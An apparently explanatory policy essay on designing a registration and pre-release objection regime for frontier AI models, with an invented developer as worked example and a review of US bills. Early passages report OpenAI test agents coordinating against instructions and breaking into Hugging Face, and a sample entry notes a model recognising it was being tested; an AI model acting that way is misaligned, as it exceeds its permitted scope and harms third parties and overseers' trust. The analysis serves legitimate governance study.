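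| On crossing 10^26 FLOP | About 30 April | Compute actually used so far | Little more information, two months later |
| Before internal use | 5 July | Final size and compute, first test results, planned uses | Companies may disagree about when use begins |
| Before release | 31 August | Almost everything | The model may already have been at work for weeks |

McKernon and colleagues note that American companies must register new drugs before clinical trials begin and pesticides before making them, and that regulators review nuclear plants from the design stage. In each case the deadline falls before the product can harm the public. By the same principle, the deadline for registering AI models should now come before public release, which is the point McKernon and colleagues chose, because OpenAI's internal agents broke into other organisations' systems in 2026 without having been released.

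If developers file when a training run crosses a threshold, they can report a fact rather than a forecast. This rule would also cover runs that grew larger than planned. Under the EU's lower threshold, though, the filing would come only days after training began.

The start of internal use is harder to date. Charnock and colleagues recount that Anthropic has said its staff widely used its Mythos model during the later stages of its development, so use can begin before training ends. It can also be unclear whether testing counts as use. Chan and colleagues describe how the Hugging Face break-in involved about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests separately but coordinated through a makeshift message board. OpenAI was testing these agents rather than using them for its work, so it might reasonably have argued that no filing was due.

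A law could set the deadline at the first time a model runs as an agent on the company's network, whether for work or in a test. But developers often let models use software tools during reinforcement learning, so this deadline might fall in the middle of training, when they have few results to report.

Having the developer complete one entry in stages is better than setting any single deadline, much as Mulani and Whittlestone proposed for their voluntary training reports. Northlake would file a page of plans in February, add its first test results and intended internal uses by 5 July, and complete the entry before release. If it abandoned the model in May, it would mark the entry as closed and file nothing more. A government that can manage only two stages should keep the first and the last, and require the last before internal use or release, whichever comes first.

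### Model families and full filings

Companies release so many variants that a full entry for each would overwhelm everybody. GPT-3 was a family of eight models when OpenAI announced it, and by 2024 at least fifty models went under the name. McKernon and colleagues borrow a solution from American drug registration, where one entry can cover the same medicine in several strengths. A developer would group related versions into a model family and describe only the most capable one in full. After the first filing, its duties would be as follows:

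- Twice a year, it confirms that the entry is still accurate or corrects it.
- It makes a full new filing if a version exceeds the family's previous best by 20 percent in size, training compute or amount of data, or by a similar margin on a test of a dangerous ability.
- For any other new version, it reports only the name.

Northlake's first version took 2.0 × 10^26 FLOP, so the threshold for a full filing is 2.4 × 10^26, which is 20 percent higher. If further training brings a second version to 2.3 × 10^26, an increase of 15 percent, Northlake reports only the new version's name. If the second version reaches 2.5 × 10^26, an increase of 25 percent, Northlake makes a full filing.

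The rule can miss a large increase made in small steps, because it compares each version only with the best one before it. Suppose Northlake releases ten more versions, each with 15 percent more compute than the last. No step reaches 20 percent, but together they multiply compute by 1.15^10, or about 4. The family would go from 2.0 to 8.1 × 10^26 FLOP without a full filing. Northlake would have reported only names, so officials might not notice the increase unless the twice-yearly review required a new description of its current best version.

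Measuring growth from the last full filing closes the gap. For the first step, to 2.3 × 10^26, Northlake would still file only the new version's name. The second step, to about 2.65 × 10^26, would be 32 percent above the original and require a full filing, which would become the new baseline. Northlake would make five full filings over the ten steps. It should also report the compute for each version it names. This adds one number to the form and lets officials see how compute is growing.

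The permitted margin of error also loosens the rule. Northlake could report its first version as 2.2 × 10^26, which is 10 percent too high, and so raise the trigger for a full filing to 2.64 × 10^26. It could then report a later version that actually used 2.9 × 10^26 as 2.61 × 10^26, which is 10 percent too low. Compute would have grown by 45 percent without a full filing, although both figures were within the permitted margin. Requiring developers to use the same counting method for every version in a family would prevent most of this.

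A more serious weakness is that a new version can be far more capable without using 20 percent more of anything. The condition on dangerous abilities is supposed to catch such a version, but McKernon and colleagues acknowledge that reliable tests for those abilities did not exist when they wrote. Percentages also work badly on test scores. A rise from 10 to 12 points is a 20 percent increase that may mean nothing, while a model that has already scored 85 out of 100 can never improve by 20 percent. McKernon and colleagues suggest using a fixed score instead, such as 80 percent on a test of whether a model can copy itself and survive without help. A government could add the simpler condition that any version requires a full filing if it leads the developer to tighten its own safeguards.

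Time limits provide another check, but the proposal contains two different ones. One passage requires a full filing for any version released more than three years after the initial registration. Another requires any version released more than two years after registration to go into a new family. A new family presumably starts with a full filing, so the three-year limit would never have any effect. Legislators should keep the two-year limit. The proposal's reason for it is that better methods can make a later model much stronger at the same size. Even so, a company that released a version every ten weeks could take all ten of the 15 percent steps within two years.

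Developers would have a reason to put all their models into one family, since most versions would then need only a name. To discourage this, every member of a family would have to meet the same security requirements and be equally open. If one version became powerful enough to face a new legal duty, the duty would apply to the whole family. Northlake would therefore register a small model for phones separately, because otherwise it might have to protect that model as strictly as its best one.

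McKernon and colleagues settled on twice-yearly review because they thought that the quarterly updates the Commerce Department had proposed would put constant pressure on companies for little extra information, and that a year was too long. New York requires renewal only every two years, although developers there must also report material changes. Different fields in an entry need different schedules. Twice-yearly review is enough for documentation and monitoring plans, but the share of research done by AI needs a quarterly update, and Charnock and colleagues would repeat tests of internal models at least every 90 days. Developers should tell officials about a new emergency number or a plan to publish weights before the change takes effect.

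### A completed entry

Northlake's entry might look like this on the day before release. The figures are invented but consistent with one another. The first stage of training uses 6 × (4 × 10^11 active parameters) × (7.5 × 10^13 tokens) = 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP, and later stages add 0.2 × 10^26 FLOP. The last row comes from the separate company-wide record that Northlake keeps.

| Field | Northlake's entry | When Northlake must update it |
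|---|---|---|
| Developer | Northlake Inc., with company number and head office address | Within ten days of a change |
| Emergency contact | Duty desk, staffed day and night, with authority to suspend the model | Before the number changes |
| Model | Kestrel family, version 1.0; release planned for 1 September | On release, withdrawal or a new version |
| Training compute | 2.0 × 10^26 FLOP, including all later training | Full filing at 2.4 × 10^26 |
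| Size | 3 × 10^12 parameters, of which 4 × 10^11 are active | Full filing at 3.6 × 10^12 in total or 4.8 × 10^11 active |
| Data | 7.5 × 10^13 tokens of text, images and computer code; no genetic data | Full filing at 9 × 10^13 tokens, or for a new type of data |
| Hardware | Trained on rented chips with a combined peak speed of 4.8 × 10^19 operations per second; provider named | When another provider starts running the model |
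| Architecture | Transformer that uses some of its parameters for each token; reads text and images, writes text | With each full filing |
| Openness | Closed; customers can use the model but not download it | Before any release of weights or code |
| Security | Weights encrypted; 40 employees have access; outside test in June found two faults, both fixed | Twice a year, and after a breach |
| Tests | Exploited 14 of 40 software flaws without help; no significant help to novices in biology; mentioned being tested in 12 percent of runs | Every 90 days, and with each full filing |
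| Functions | General assistant for writing, programming and research; advanced cybersecurity work for vetted customers only | Before relaxing a restriction |
| Monitoring | Watches for attempts to break into networks; suspends the account within an hour; tells the government within 72 hours if an attack succeeds | Twice a year, and after an incident |
| Internal use | Since 6 July, writes code and runs experiments for up to six hours without supervision; experts review 60 percent of its changes to training code | Every quarter, or within four business days of a material change |
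| Research done by AI (company record) | 12 percent of research computing power, up from 9 percent the previous quarter | Every quarter, or within four business days of a change of five percentage points |

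## Getting developers to file truthfully and keeping the filings safe

Parts of Northlake's entry would interest its competitors and foreign spies, and other parts might bring awkward questions from officials. The company therefore has some reason to file late, understate a figure or not file at all.

### Fines for failing to file

The simplest penalty is a fixed fine. The UK's Companies House, for example, can charge foreign owners of British property a fixed sum, a daily sum or both if they fail to register. McKernon and colleagues doubt that any fixed amount would suit both a small academic team and a company with billions in revenue. They recommend fining AI developers either a daily amount or a share of annual turnover, depending on how serious and frequent the violations are.

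Suppose Northlake has a turnover of $2 billion and expects to gain $5 million by hiding its plans from the government for a year. A year of New York's daily fines would cost it $365,000, so Northlake would still profit from hiding them even if it were certain to be caught. A fine of 1 percent of turnover would cost $20 million, so filing would be the better choice if the chance of getting caught were above 25 percent.

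Regulators collect sums of this size. Pfizer paid $2.3 billion in 2009, or 4.6 percent of its turnover, for promoting drugs for unapproved uses, and Volkswagen paid $4.3 billion over software that cheated emissions tests. But these were penalties for deception, and a court would probably think them excessive for filing a form late. Volkswagen also cheated for years despite the risk of a huge fine, until independent researchers measured its cars' emissions on the road.

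A fine set as a share of turnover would not deter a laboratory that has no sales. The law could instead set the maximum fine at a share of turnover or of the training run's cost, whichever is higher. Northlake's run takes about 140 million chip-hours, which would cost roughly $280 million at $2 per chip-hour, so a fine of 5 percent of that cost would be about $14 million.

A sensible scheme would charge a modest daily fine for late filing and reserve large fines for lies and deliberate evasion. It should also reduce the fine for a company that comes forward, because a developer that discovers it missed a deadline last year may otherwise stay quiet. Honest mistakes need some protection too. California's SB 53, for example, forbids false statements about catastrophic risk but exempts those made in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

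### Making customers check the register

The use ban that Hadfield and colleagues proposed in 2023 applies to anyone who buys a model's services, including individuals and government bodies. McKernon and colleagues make it the main way to enforce registration, backed by fines. They compare it to US rules that require pharmacies to check that a prescription comes from a licensed practitioner and employers to check that a new worker may work in the country. The government needs fewer inspectors because customers do much of the checking.

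To make this possible, the register would give each model a public identifier and issue its developer a digital certificate. A customer's software could check the certificate automatically, much as a web browser checks a website's certificate.

A hospital software company that wants to build on Northlake's model, Kestrel 1.0, could look up the model's identifier and ask for a warranty, a binding promise in the contract that every version Northlake supplies is registered. If the promise is false, the software company can claim its losses from Northlake. Northlake earns about $5.5 million a day, so losing even a tenth of its customers would cost it far more than New York's daily fine.

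A model may be missing from the register because it is below the compute threshold or because its developer is hiding it. Customers cannot tell which, since developers usually keep training compute secret. The contract therefore needs to let the developer promise instead that the model does not have to be registered, and the law should protect a customer who relied on that promise in good faith. Without that protection, cautious companies would refuse every unlisted model, and small developers would have to register just to sell their models.

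The ban also shouldn't take effect immediately. McKernon and colleagues suggest that it could start 6 to 12 months after the register opens, so that customers have time to learn about it. A grace period would also be useful when a registration lapses, because a hospital shouldn't have to switch off its software the day after Northlake forgets to renew an entry.

Even a well-designed ban would not reach everyone:

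- **Individual users.** McKernon and colleagues accept that prosecuting ordinary people for using a chatbot would waste public money. They expect more from duties on companies that put models into phones, search engines and other software.
- **Foreign models.** A foreign developer with few customers in the country may not care about losing them. The ban would then mostly hurt domestic companies, whose rivals abroad could go on using the model.
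- **Downloaded weights.** Somebody who downloads a model from the internet may have no contract with its developer, so nobody gives a warranty. The register could publish a digital fingerprint of the original file, but changing a single number in the model changes the fingerprint. Large hosting and cloud companies could still check the models they offer.

Nor would the ban reach a developer with no customers, or make any filing accurate.

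To look for missing filings, officials can compare the register with public lists of notable models every few months and write to developers that don't appear in it. They can also count how often customers consult the register. If hundreds of companies sell products built on frontier models but the register gets only a few searches and certificate checks a month, most customers are ignoring the ban.

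### Checking a compute figure

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) divides verification into checking that declarations of compute use are accurate and checking that there are no undeclared uses. Checking accuracy is easier because officials know where to look.

Suppose Northlake tells the registration office that training Kestrel took 9 × 10^25 FLOP, just below the threshold of 10^26, when it actually took 2 × 10^26. The easiest check is to ask for several numbers that have to agree with one another. Training compute depends on the number of active parameters and training tokens, so Northlake would have to understate at least one of those too.

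Next, the official can ask Northlake's cloud provider for its billing records, which show which chips Northlake rented and for how long. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates this kind of monitoring as possible today. In this case, the records show 48,000 chips, each rated at 10^15 operations per second, running for 122 days. At full speed, the chips could have performed 5.1 × 10^26 operations. The true figure means the chips averaged 40 percent of full speed, which is normal for training. Northlake's false figure would mean 18 percent, low enough to justify a question.

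Northlake might reply that half the chips were serving customers, and no one could disprove this from the bill. A provider that sees only chip-hours can confirm only the maximum compute a developer could have used for training, which limits the outside check that *Training Compute Thresholds* relies on.

Northlake could also rent 24,000 chips from each of two providers, so that neither saw the whole run. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends that cloud providers report each developer's compute use to the regulator, which could then add up the totals. This works only if providers check who their customers really are, since Northlake could use a subsidiary with another name. A developer that owns its data centres has no cloud bill at all, so officials would need other evidence, most of which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* assesses:

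| Evidence | What it can reveal about a false compute figure | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | How many chips the developer bought, and so the most it could have computed | Which model the chips trained |
| Electricity use | When a data centre was running hard, and roughly how many chips it has | Whether the chips were training a model or simulating the climate |
| Software that classifies computing jobs | Whether a job looks like AI training, with 95 percent accuracy in one set of tests | Whether a developer has disguised the job, because nobody has tested this systematically |
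| Meters built into chips | How many operations each chip performed | Anything soon, as they need 18 months to 4 years of development and about 4 more years to spread |

National totals don't help find a single hidden run. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPU AI chips in the third quarter of 2026, with the computing power of 2 million Nvidia H100s. Northlake's 48,000 chips, each roughly as fast as an H100, would equal 2.4 percent of the computing power that this one supplier shipped that quarter.

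An honest compute figure can also look false. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run declared as 10^25 FLOP might have taken 1.5 × 10^25. By the same ratio, a developer could report 7 × 10^25 FLOP, below a 10^26 threshold, while its chips performed 1.05 × 10^26. The law should specify whether repeated calculations count, and the form could ask for the totals with and without them.

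An auditor can look for undeclared runs by adding up the known work of a company's chips and comparing the total with their capacity. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how a developer could use this method to prove that it had not trained a model above a threshold. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a system in which companies would log every computing job for auditors. Dean and Larsen think that the basic version could not withstand determined cheating, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent.

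Even that error may be too large when the company is very big. If it applies to total compute, a company with 500,000 chips like Northlake's could hide the work of 30,000. At 40 percent of full speed, those 30,000 chips would perform 3.8 × 10^26 operations in a year, enough to train a frontier model. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) points out that a company can also do forbidden work on chips that nobody monitors effectively.

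Published test scores are weak evidence of how much compute a developer used. If Kestrel beats models trained with twice as much compute, Northlake may have lied about its compute, or it may have better methods. According to IT之家, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said the company believes it trains its models more efficiently than its competitors do. Officials can use independent tests to check the results a developer has filed, but an unusually good score is only a reason to ask about the developer's compute.

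### Audits and whistleblowers

An outside auditor could settle the question about Kestrel. With access to Northlake's systems, she could read the training logs, count the tokens and repeat a short stretch of training to see whether it produces the same result. She would still depend on Northlake to show her every system.

The public may not see what such an auditor finds. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), the evaluation group METR had deep access to the company. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the material could help other AI developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts. A registration law could require auditors to give the government the full report.

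Who pays for an audit also affects how far officials can trust it. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI paid for the $400,000 in computing credits that METR used to investigate the break-in at Hugging Face. A government could charge all large developers a fee and choose the auditors itself. Some states are starting to set standards for auditors. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight, according to safety* (2026) reports that California's legislature has passed a bill to certify independent verifiers by 2028, and that a proposed second RAISE Act in New York would require audits by state-licensed firms.

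Auditing compute is easier than auditing safety claims, because checking compute is mostly arithmetic. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) points out that developers make important judgements about what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing. Lena adds that even under the EU's new enforcement powers, developers do not have to disclose these judgements as decisions. Governments could ask for them directly in the register.

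Whistleblowers are most useful for finding training runs that a company never declared. An engineer who has worked on a secret cluster can tell officials where it is, which no audit of the declared systems would reveal. But she may know about only one stage of training, so an auditor would still need to confirm her estimate of the total computing power used.

Legal protection should cover the people likely to have this knowledge. California's legislators removed contractors from the whistleblower protections in SB 53, although a technician who installs or maintains a cluster may well be a contractor. The federal FRONTIER bill would let members of the public report incidents in confidence, but *Congress moves at tech pace* criticizes it for having no whistleblower protection.

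An office can measure how well its checks work by auditing a few entries at random each year and publishing how many were wrong. It can also watch for errors that come to light in other ways. If a company made a public statement about its training compute, as Anthropic did, and the statement contradicted the register, the office's checks would have failed.

### What to publish and what to withhold

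McKernon and colleagues would at first publish only whether a developer has registered a particular model. They worry that test results could teach criminals how to misuse a model, that hardware locations could guide saboteurs and that technical details could encourage companies to race one another. They add that a government could set up a confidential register faster, because it would face less public scrutiny and less resistance from developers. But with less scrutiny, the public would find it harder to tell whether the office running it was doing its job.

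Some of this information also becomes less sensitive with time. McCandlish admitted that disclosing Anthropic's training compute had a competitive cost, but thought the issue had become too important to keep the information secret. A register could therefore release different facts at different times:

| Information | Who could see it |
|---|---|
| Developer, model name, identifier and registration date | Everyone, at once |
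| Training compute and model size | Officials at once, and everyone a year after release |
| Summary of dangerous abilities and safeguards | Everyone at release, without details that would help an attacker |
| Full test results, hardware and security faults | Only officials who need them |
| Names of the people with access to the weights | Inspectors visiting the company |

A promise of confidentiality does little good if anyone can obtain the filings through a public-records request. The US Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In 2019 the Supreme Court held that the exemption covers commercial information that a company customarily keeps private, at least when the government has promised to protect it. Northlake could probably rely on the exemption for its compute figure, but not if it had already published the figure in a press release.

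State laws vary. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes that New York exempts its incident reports altogether. A blanket exemption can hide officials' mistakes as well as trade secrets. If an office ignored a warning for three months, journalists might never find out. A better law would list the protected fields and make the company justify any further claim of secrecy. The office could then publish how much it had withheld, and a steady increase would suggest that companies were claiming too much.

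### Protecting the register from theft

A register puts the secrets of several companies in one place, and a small AI office that keeps one could be breached. Even the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency was breached in January 2024, when intruders broke into a system that held security plans for high-risk chemical plants. The agency found no evidence that the intruders had copied the plans, but it could not rule out that they had seen them.

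McKernon and colleagues would give access only to approved officials and suggest drawing on international standards such as ISO/IEC 27001. But the safest approach is not to collect the most dangerous details. Northlake could keep its full security report on its own premises and file only the report's digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the text. A visiting inspector could later recalculate the code to confirm that nobody had altered the report, and anyone who stole the code would learn nothing from it.

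A new register should also use post-quantum encryption from the start. Thieves can copy encrypted files now and wait until they can decrypt them, and the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found in 2026 may have shortened that wait.

A theft from the register may leave no obvious trace. The office can record every time someone opens an entry and add a few fake entries that no official would have a reason to open. It should also compare developers' answers from year to year. If companies used to describe their security faults in detail and now write a single vague sentence, they may have stopped trusting the register.

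### Sharing filings with other agencies and states

The office that receives filings should share some of them with other officials. If Northlake reports that Kestrel can break into a common type of industrial controller, the officials who protect power stations need to know, wherever they work. At present, New York and California each receive the reports their own laws require, and most states have no such law.

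*New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states share these reports securely through a platform that already exists for financial regulation. New York is well placed to try this because its AI office belongs to the Department of Financial Services, and using an existing platform would save states the time and cost of building one. Narayan is particularly concerned about models that companies run internally, sometimes with fewer safeguards than their public products have.

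The channel would still need rules on who may use it. California's reports go to its Office of Emergency Services, which might need special access because it is not a financial regulator. A report that New York law protects from disclosure could become public if it were shared with a state whose records law differs, so each recipient would first have to show that it could keep the report confidential.

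More copies also mean more chances of a leak. If each state holding a copy had a 2 percent chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 18 percent with ten states and 64 percent with fifty. New York could reduce the risk by letting officials in other states read reports on its own system without downloading them, and by sending most states only a short warning.

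Sharing with the federal government may also become important because developers might file once in Washington instead of separately in each state. California, New York and Illinois let developers meet some state duties by complying with substantially equivalent federal standards, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). A single filing would save developers some paperwork, but the states could lose access to the reports unless they had a right to read the federal copies.

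Regulators can test how they share reports across states by running a drill. New York could enter a mock report about a threat to power stations on a Friday evening and time how long it takes to reach the person in another state who would have to act on it. If the report is still in somebody's inbox on Monday, the channel is too slow to serve as a warning system.

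## Adding a period in which the government can object

An objection window lets the responsible official delay a release for a fixed time, after which the developer may go ahead. Registration alone doesn't allow this, even if the filing describing the release reaches her within hours.

If the regulator falls behind, companies release models that nobody has reviewed, so the regulator has a strong reason to look at the most worrying ones first. Developers also get a date they can plan around, but they all have to wait, including those whose models worry nobody.

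### Three windows in the United States

Officials rarely use their power to extend the 30-day wait for large mergers. In fiscal year 2023, companies reported 1,805 deals, and the FTC and the Justice Department extended the wait for 37 of them, or 2 percent, by demanding more documents.

A second objection period comes before a new drug is first tested on people. The company sends the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its animal results, manufacturing details and trial plan, and may begin 30 days after the agency receives them unless the agency imposes a "clinical hold". FDA researchers looked at 1,410 of these applications from a single year and found that the agency had put 125 of them, about 9 percent, on hold.

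The FDA also has a 75-day window to object to new ingredients in dietary supplements. The manufacturer must send its evidence that the ingredient can reasonably be expected to be safe, and the agency may reply with a letter of objection. The letter doesn't ban the ingredient, so if the company sells the supplement anyway, the government has to go to court and prove that the product breaks the law. Industry consultants who have counted the letters generally find that the FDA objected to more than half of the notices or found them incomplete.

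| | Large mergers | First trials of new drugs | New dietary ingredients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 30 days | 30 days | 75 days |
| Main ground for objecting | The deal would substantially reduce competition | Unreasonable risk to patients, or too little information to judge the risk | Too little evidence of safety |
| Who can stop the activity | A court | The FDA | A court, after an objection letter |
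| If the evidence is unclear | The deal goes ahead | The FDA can hold the trial | The company can sell, but risks a lawsuit |
| How often officials step in | About 2 percent of filings | About 9 percent | Probably more than half |

Companies must report a merger if it is large, and most large mergers do no harm. A supplement maker must present a case for safety to the FDA, and many present a poor one. The differences in the last row therefore do not show that the FDA is stricter than the merger agencies. An objection period for AI models that was triggered by a compute threshold would select filings by size, as merger review does. Whether officials objected to 2 percent of the models or to half would then depend mainly on what the law required developers to show.

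### When the clock starts and how long it runs

The simplest rule is to start the objection period on the day the notice arrives. A developer could abuse this by sending a nearly blank form, so the office needs a short time, perhaps five working days, to return an incomplete notice with a list of what is missing. If the office doesn't return the notice within that time, the period should count from the day of arrival.

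The objection period has to give officials enough time to do their work and also fit the developer's schedule. A 30-day period need not delay Northlake's release on 1 September, because the company can spend July testing and still file in time. With a 90-day period, it would have to file by 3 June, while the model was still in training and had no final results. If Northlake waited until 6 July to file its first results, it could not release the model until early October.

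A month is long enough for specialists to check a developer's test results and repeat a few of the tests, but too short for a six-week review like Transluce's at OpenAI. However, a longer wait can easily lose more than it saves. In the earlier worked example, an extra 30 days for every model would lose nearly three times what the test results saved, unless developers used the wait for testing they would have done anyway. An AI office should be able to end a wait early, as the merger agencies can.

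### What officials must show

The grounds on which the government can object matter more than the length of the objection period. Under merger law, the government has to prove its case. Officials can object to a drug trial because they don't have enough information, which puts the burden on the company, even though the trial can begin if they don't object.

The rule for drug trials is attractive for AI because the developer has the model, the test records and the staff who understand both. If a developer has not tested whether its model can help someone make a biological weapon, the government should not have to prove that the model can. But nobody can yet measure catastrophic risk well, so officials could object to any frontier model for lack of evidence, and if they did so whenever they were unsure, they would be running a licensing system.

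A law could limit this ground for objecting to items on a published list. If Northlake left out a required test, officials could object until it supplied the results. If it had supplied everything, they would need evidence of danger. The law should not require them to show that a model is more likely than not to be dangerous, because they could never show this for the flagged models in the worked example. A better standard would be "a substantial risk of severe harm". The law should name a few kinds of harm, such as biological weapons, attacks on computer networks and loss of control over the model, because officials could otherwise object for political reasons.

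### Whether an agency or a court decides

An agency can act in a day, and it employs people who understand the tests. The FDA imposes clinical holds itself, often by telephone first. It must give the company a written explanation within 30 days, and it must respond within 30 days after the company has answered every point.

Giving one agency this power requires some trust in whichever government is in office. The Cato Institute points out that the Trump administration gave no public explanation for its export controls on Fable and Mythos. A company whose main product was blocked might prefer to appeal to a judge rather than to the officials who blocked it.

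A judge can grant a temporary order within days, but usually only if the government can show that it is likely to win. The government may have had the test results for only three weeks by then, and a full merger trial takes months to prepare. The best compromise is probably to let the agency object first, with written reasons, and to make the objection lapse after a few weeks unless a court extends it. A bad objection would then delay the developer by weeks rather than a year.

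### What silence means later

A developer will want assurance that officials can't change their minds once the period for objecting ends. None of the three American periods comes with that assurance. The FDA can halt a trial already under way, and under its rules, not responding to a notice about a dietary ingredient doesn't count as finding the ingredient safe. The merger agencies can sue over a deal they previously let through. For example, the FTC allowed Facebook to buy Instagram in 2012, sued to undo the purchase in 2020 and lost in 2025.

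The Instagram case shows that a later challenge may achieve little. By the time the FTC sued, eight years of business decisions depended on the deal. Officials could still act effectively years later if an AI model runs only on its developer's computers. But if the developer publishes the weights, the window is officials' last useful chance to object.

An AI law should therefore keep the government's other powers intact after the objection period ends, and it should forbid developers from advertising the government's silence as approval. It should also limit what that silence covers. If Northlake waits 30 days without an objection and then retrains the model to be much better at breaking into networks, it should have to give notice again.

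### The federal bills

Several bills and drafts in Congress contain parts of an objection window. A complete one would require developers to notify the government before releasing a model and then wait, and would give the government the power to block the release.

The closest proposal to a notification system with an objection period is the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a bill that Mitt Romney and four other U.S. senators introduced that December. It would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Before deploying one, a developer would have had to run a test designed by a new office in the Commerce Department and submit the results with a written notice. The office could then have reviewed the model for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, and prohibited its deployment if the developer had not done enough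 to reduce them. A developer that knowingly defied a prohibition would have risked ten years in prison.

The sponsors described this as a 90-day window with a "presumption of approval", according to the Office of Sen. Hassan's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*. But the bill does not require the developer to wait. It bans deploying a model that the office has prohibited, but not one still under review. Northlake could have filed its notice on 31 August and released the model the next day. The bill would have let the Commerce Secretary set timelines by regulation, which might have filled the gap.

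The text leaves two more gaps. The 90 days begin when the office accepts the notice, but the bill sets no deadline for accepting it. The bill also does not specify what happens if the office takes longer than 90 days. In *Brock v. Pierce County* (1986), the Supreme Court held that a federal agency does not automatically lose its power to act by missing a deadline in a statute. An official might therefore have been able to prohibit a model on day 120. To give developers certainty, the law would need to state that the power to object ends with the window. This bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

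The main bill of 2026, the FRONTIER Act, has no waiting period, by contrast. Jay Obernolte introduced it as H.R. 9925 on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require large developers to register with the Commerce Department every year, giving almost the same company details as New York requires. All frontier developers would have to publish a report on each new model "before, or concurrently with" its deployment, so they could release the report and the model at the same time.

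The power to block comes from a separate section on emergencies, which would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. That means a present or impending risk that one incident would cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Defying an order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day (Office of Rep. Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026).

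Suppose the Secretary reads Northlake's report on 1 September and serves a provisional order on 3 September. Northlake has ten days to ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. If Northlake asks on the last day, the Secretary has until 13 October to decide. The provisional order lapses on 18 October, 45 days after it began, unless the Secretary has replaced it with a final order. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding. Northlake cannot challenge the order in court before it becomes final, except on constitutional grounds. Once it is final, the court may overturn it only if it is unlawful or arbitrary.

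This power is broader than an objection window in one respect, because the Secretary can use it at any time, even on a model that never leaves the company. It is weaker against an irreversible release. If Northlake had published the model's weights on 1 September, thousands of people could have had copies before the order arrived two days later. The bill offers some earlier warning for the largest developers, which must hire licensed outside evaluators. These evaluators report at least every six months and must tell the Secretary about an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours.

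Senate negotiators were working on another bill in September, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters. The bill would let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe and let the company challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had published no text and were still discussing how much power the government would have, so it was unclear whether developers would have to wait.

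Anthropic's position seems to have changed during the year. In June the company asked Congress to let the government block or delay dangerous deployments, according to Quartz (2026). Its draft bill, which leaked in October, would require Commerce to ask a federal court to block them. The grounds resemble those in the FRONTIER Act. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) describes them as a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. Evaluators would have to report such a risk to Commerce within 72 hours of completing their assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). None of the published accounts mentions a waiting period before release.

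The court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*). It would have to weigh the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not require the court to weigh the harm of not blocking the model. A judge would presumably consider some of that harm anyway in deciding whether the risk was grave and imminent. The larger difficulty is that, without a waiting period, Commerce would have to prepare a detailed case while people were already using the model.

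Hashim reads the draft as a company's attempt to protect itself from a capricious government, which is understandable after the export controls. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that critics complained the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that Anthropic promised to revise it. The company's head of federal affairs, quoted at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), said the draft left out some things Anthropic would eventually like to see in law.

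| Proposal | Notice before release | Duty to wait | Who could block a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (2024) | Yes, with results of an official test | Not stated, although a review could take 90 days | An office in the Commerce Department, with an appeal to the Secretary |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | A public report, which may appear at the moment of release | No | The Commerce Secretary, in an emergency |
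| Senate draft (September 2026) | Not published | Not published | The government, subject to a challenge in court |
| Anthropic's draft (October 2026) | Evaluators report imminent risks | None reported | A federal court, at Commerce's request |

Other measures supply only one part of an objection period. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a House bill of June 2026, would give developers seven days to report dangerous abilities, security breaches and safety incidents, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The article mentions no power to hold a model back. An executive order of 2 June set up a 30-day review, but the review is voluntary (Digital Applied, 2026). Legislators could create most of a complete objection period by adding a 30-day wait to the notice in the 2024 bill.

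### How many models would be waiting at once

Merger officials review each deal once, but AI companies release new models frequently, which may be the hardest practical problem for an objection period. Google DeepMind released four models in seven weeks in the autumn of 2026, as the testing firm Artificial Analysis noted in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

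The average number of models waiting equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the length of the wait. Four models in 49 days is about 0.082 a day, so for this one company:

- a 30-day window would hold 0.082 × 30, or about 2.4 models at a time
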